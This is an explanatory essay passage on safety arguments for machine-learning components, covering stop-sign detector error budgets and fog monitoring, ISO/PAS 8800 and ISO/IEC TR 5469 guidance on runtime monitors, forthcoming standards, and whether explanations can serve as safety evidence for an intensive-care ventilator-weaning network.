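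A single broken assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose the car meets 2% of its stop signs in thick fog, where the classifier misreads 30% and the check catches only half of the misreadings. Undetected misreadings in fog then make up 0.3% of all stop signs. Adding the limit of 0.075% for the other signs brings the total to about 0.37%, nearly four times the permitted rate. The original test could not reveal this problem because all 4,000 signs came from clear or slightly hazy days.

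The engineers could add a fog detector that stops the car from relying on the classifier. It would have to detect at least 92 of every 100 foggy scenes to bring the total back below 0.1%, and more if it tends to miss the same scenes that the classifier misclassifies. The safety case therefore needs another claim, with its own evidence, that the car can detect when it has left its operating conditions. It also needs a claim about false alarms, because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind.

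### A published argument

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a similar argument for a stop-sign detector. It illustrates the ISO specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800.

Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives requirements for single images from it. The detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of the images that contain them, place each within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report no stop sign in more than 99% of the images without one. Hawkins then combines these requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector must reach the target across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare,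 darkness, damage and obstruction.

A detector that finds signs in 95% of images could miss very different numbers of signs altogether, depending on whether its misses in successive images are independent. If they were, it would miss the same sign ten times in a row only about once in ten trillion signs. But a detector that found 95% of signs in every image and the other 5% in none, perhaps because stickers cover them, would meet the same 95% figure over all images and miss one sign in twenty. The limit on false detections also applies to single images. At 30 images a second, a 1% rate would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car has to combine several images before it brakes.

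In the tests, the chosen network stayed above the target up to a haze level of 0.5. If that scale is the one in the haze formula of Vardal and colleagues, each pixel at this level is half original image and half haze colour. The argument has no support above that level. A car on the road can't read the haze level, so it needs a measurement that shows when real fog has become as harmful as the artificial haze at that level. The first stage of Hawkins's design can reject images, for example those that are too dark or noisy, and put the car into a safe state. That stage is itself a plausibility check, and the safety case would need evidence that it rejects the right images.

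Another weak point is that the images came from German roads, while the car is for British ones. Hawkins's remedy is to remove German signs that do not exist in Britain, but this does not add any British signs missing from the German data.

### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains

The general guidance on this subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged under the same title (2024).

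TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information, not requirements. A manufacturer can follow its advice but can't claim that a product complies with it.

According to Clause 9.6, heatmaps of a network's internal nodes are useful for understanding the causes of a decision, especially when the network behaves differently from what its developers intended. But the clause also states that understanding the middle layers is not enough to justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation. For instance, a middle layer might respond correctly to the red octagon of a stop sign, but a sticker on the sign might override that response in a later layer.

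Clause 10.2.2 covers monitors that detect a possible failure and switch the system to a safe state or a backup. It lists Bayesian neural networks as an explicit source of uncertainty measures, and dropout, ensembles and the softmax output as approximations. It also mentions uncertainty wrappers. According to the clause, a network's confidence is useful but needs careful calibration, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. This can happen far from the training data or after small changes to an ordinary input.

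The clause lists four matters for a developer to consider:

- which faults the monitor detects
- how those faults show themselves in operation
- how well different monitors perform
- what the system does after an alarm

A high AUROC addresses only the third. The stop-sign argument also had to show that braking was a safe response and that the alarm came early enough.

If the monitor itself uses AI, the developer also has to consider how independent it is from the network it monitors. Independence is hard to establish for dropout and heatmaps, which depend on the network's own weights, and for ensembles, whose members usually learn from the same labels. Clause 10.2.4 gives more thorough ways to make redundant systems differ, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors.

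In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 describes AI systems too narrowly. In TR 5469's account, a model holds knowledge and an algorithm queries the model, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm plays no safety role of its own, and engineers can often handle it with existing standards for ordinary software. Ladkin's counterexample is a NASA research aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the flight controls. The network's output was a command instead of a prediction, and a wrong command could directly cause harm. Ladkin also objects that TR 5469's list of definitions omits "model" and "algorithm", although its account depends on both.

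The criticism matters more for the steering networks in the driving simulator, whose outputs control the car, than for a sign classifier, which answers a question. For systems that answer questions, Ladkin proposes that engineers identify which answers could contribute to an accident, then argue that the model is accurate on those questions. The stop-sign argument follows this pattern because it limits one dangerous kind of misreading rather than the overall error rate.

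Ladkin adds that the lack of requirements may not matter much outside the standards bodies, because courts and other organisations treat even informative documents as a guide to accepted practice. A manufacturer that ignored the advice on overconfidence might later have to explain why.

### From advice to requirements

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, and also safety functions without AI that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. A rule-based monitor around a neural network would be in the second group. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will give examples of application. Voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and a committee draft can still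 change before publication.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers road vehicles, has been available since December 2024. Hawkins lists many of its requirements, including that developers must report any part of the input space where the system does not meet its safety requirements, reduce the risk from remaining errors, and specify what operational safety measures must achieve. According to All About Industries, a trade publication, the specification also requires continuous safety monitoring after release, including collecting field data and detecting anomalies. The requirements Hawkins lists do not prescribe heatmaps or ensembles, or set a maximum miss rate for a monitor, so developers can choose which check to use but must justify the choice.

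ISO now marks the specification for revision, and a series of full international standards is in preparation. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* was still a preliminary project in March 2026, and work on two supporting reports began in June. Of the two, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* is more relevant to monitors, because a common way of measuring monitors would make results easier to compare.

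A newer project aims to set numerical limits. The Chinese news report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) describes an international standard under joint Chinese and US leadership that will cover everything from safety analysis to monitoring in operation. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, gives a target of at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems. Showing this with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 30,000 hours without a failure. At 30 images a second, even 10,000 hours amount to more than a billion images, so an error rate per image is of little use until engineers know how often such errors cause the car to fail.

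Guidance on medical devices has also moved from general aims towards detail. Jia and colleagues describe a 2019 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to oversee machine-learning devices throughout their life cycle, using feedback from use to check the assumptions made before release. At a 2021 workshop, the agency treated explainability as one component of transparency. Jia and colleagues considered the objectives good but found too little detail on how to meet them, and proposed explanations as one source of evidence.

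### Are explanations safety evidence?

The example is a network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may force doctors to reinsert it urgently, while waiting too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia. The network distinguished patients who were ready from those who were not with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simple model that people can inspect directly.

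Jia and colleagues used three kinds of explanation in the safety case.

The first supported the choice of training data. The team trained one network with patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, and another without them. For one patient on whom the two networks disagreed, the team calculated which training cases had pushed the prediction towards the wrong answer. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube again, and the team decided to exclude this group. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single patient, whom the team chose because the networks disagreed.

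Feature importance scores supported the claim that the network relied on clinically sensible information. Averaged over the dataset, sedation level, oxygen supply and ventilator mode ranked highest, while age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. This ranking matched clinicians' views and the medical literature. However, the scores depend on a reference patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature, and probably no real patient has that combination of values.

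To examine robustness, the team searched for small changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, the smallest change they found altered five of the 25 features. Such a search can't prove that no smaller change exists. Jia and colleagues say that one patient is not enough, and they mark this branch of the safety case as incomplete. They also say that the evidence as a whole would not justify using the network on patients, which will often require clinical trials.

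Critics doubt that such explanations should carry any weight in decisions about patients. Jia and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. Rudin therefore wants only directly interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. For the ventilator, that could mean accepting the lower AUROC of logistic regression. Jia and colleagues would also prefer an interpretable model if it performed about as well, but they disagree with Rudin about what to do when it performs worse.

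Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam call current explanations in healthcare a "false hope". They object that an explanation describes how a model reached its output but does not establish that the output is justified, so it can give false reassurance about an individual patient. Jia and colleagues accept this description of explanations but consider it unrealistic to expect an explanation to justify a decision by itself. They think clinicians should judge whether the decision is justified, with the explanation as evidence to assess.

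This reply is stronger during development, when a team can test what an explanation suggests, than at the bedside, where a clinician usually can't. The chest X-ray study shows the danger of relying on heatmaps there, since they looked much the same for wrong flags as for correct ones.

Averages can also hide large effects on individual patients. In a hypothetical example, ethnicity has an importance of zero for 95 patients and 0.4 for the other five. The average is 0.02, which looks negligible next to 0.3 for sedation, yet ethnicity may have decided the network's output for those five. The average supports a claim about what the network generally relies on, but not about any one patient or about a limit on residual errors.

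A hospital would need a different kind of evidence to use explanations as a safety measure at the bedside. It could give clinicians a set of predictions that includes known errors, show explanations to half of the clinicians, and count how many wrong predictions each group accepts. It would also have to count the correct predictions each group rejects, because explanations that made clinicians distrust every prediction would also lead them to reject the wrong ones.
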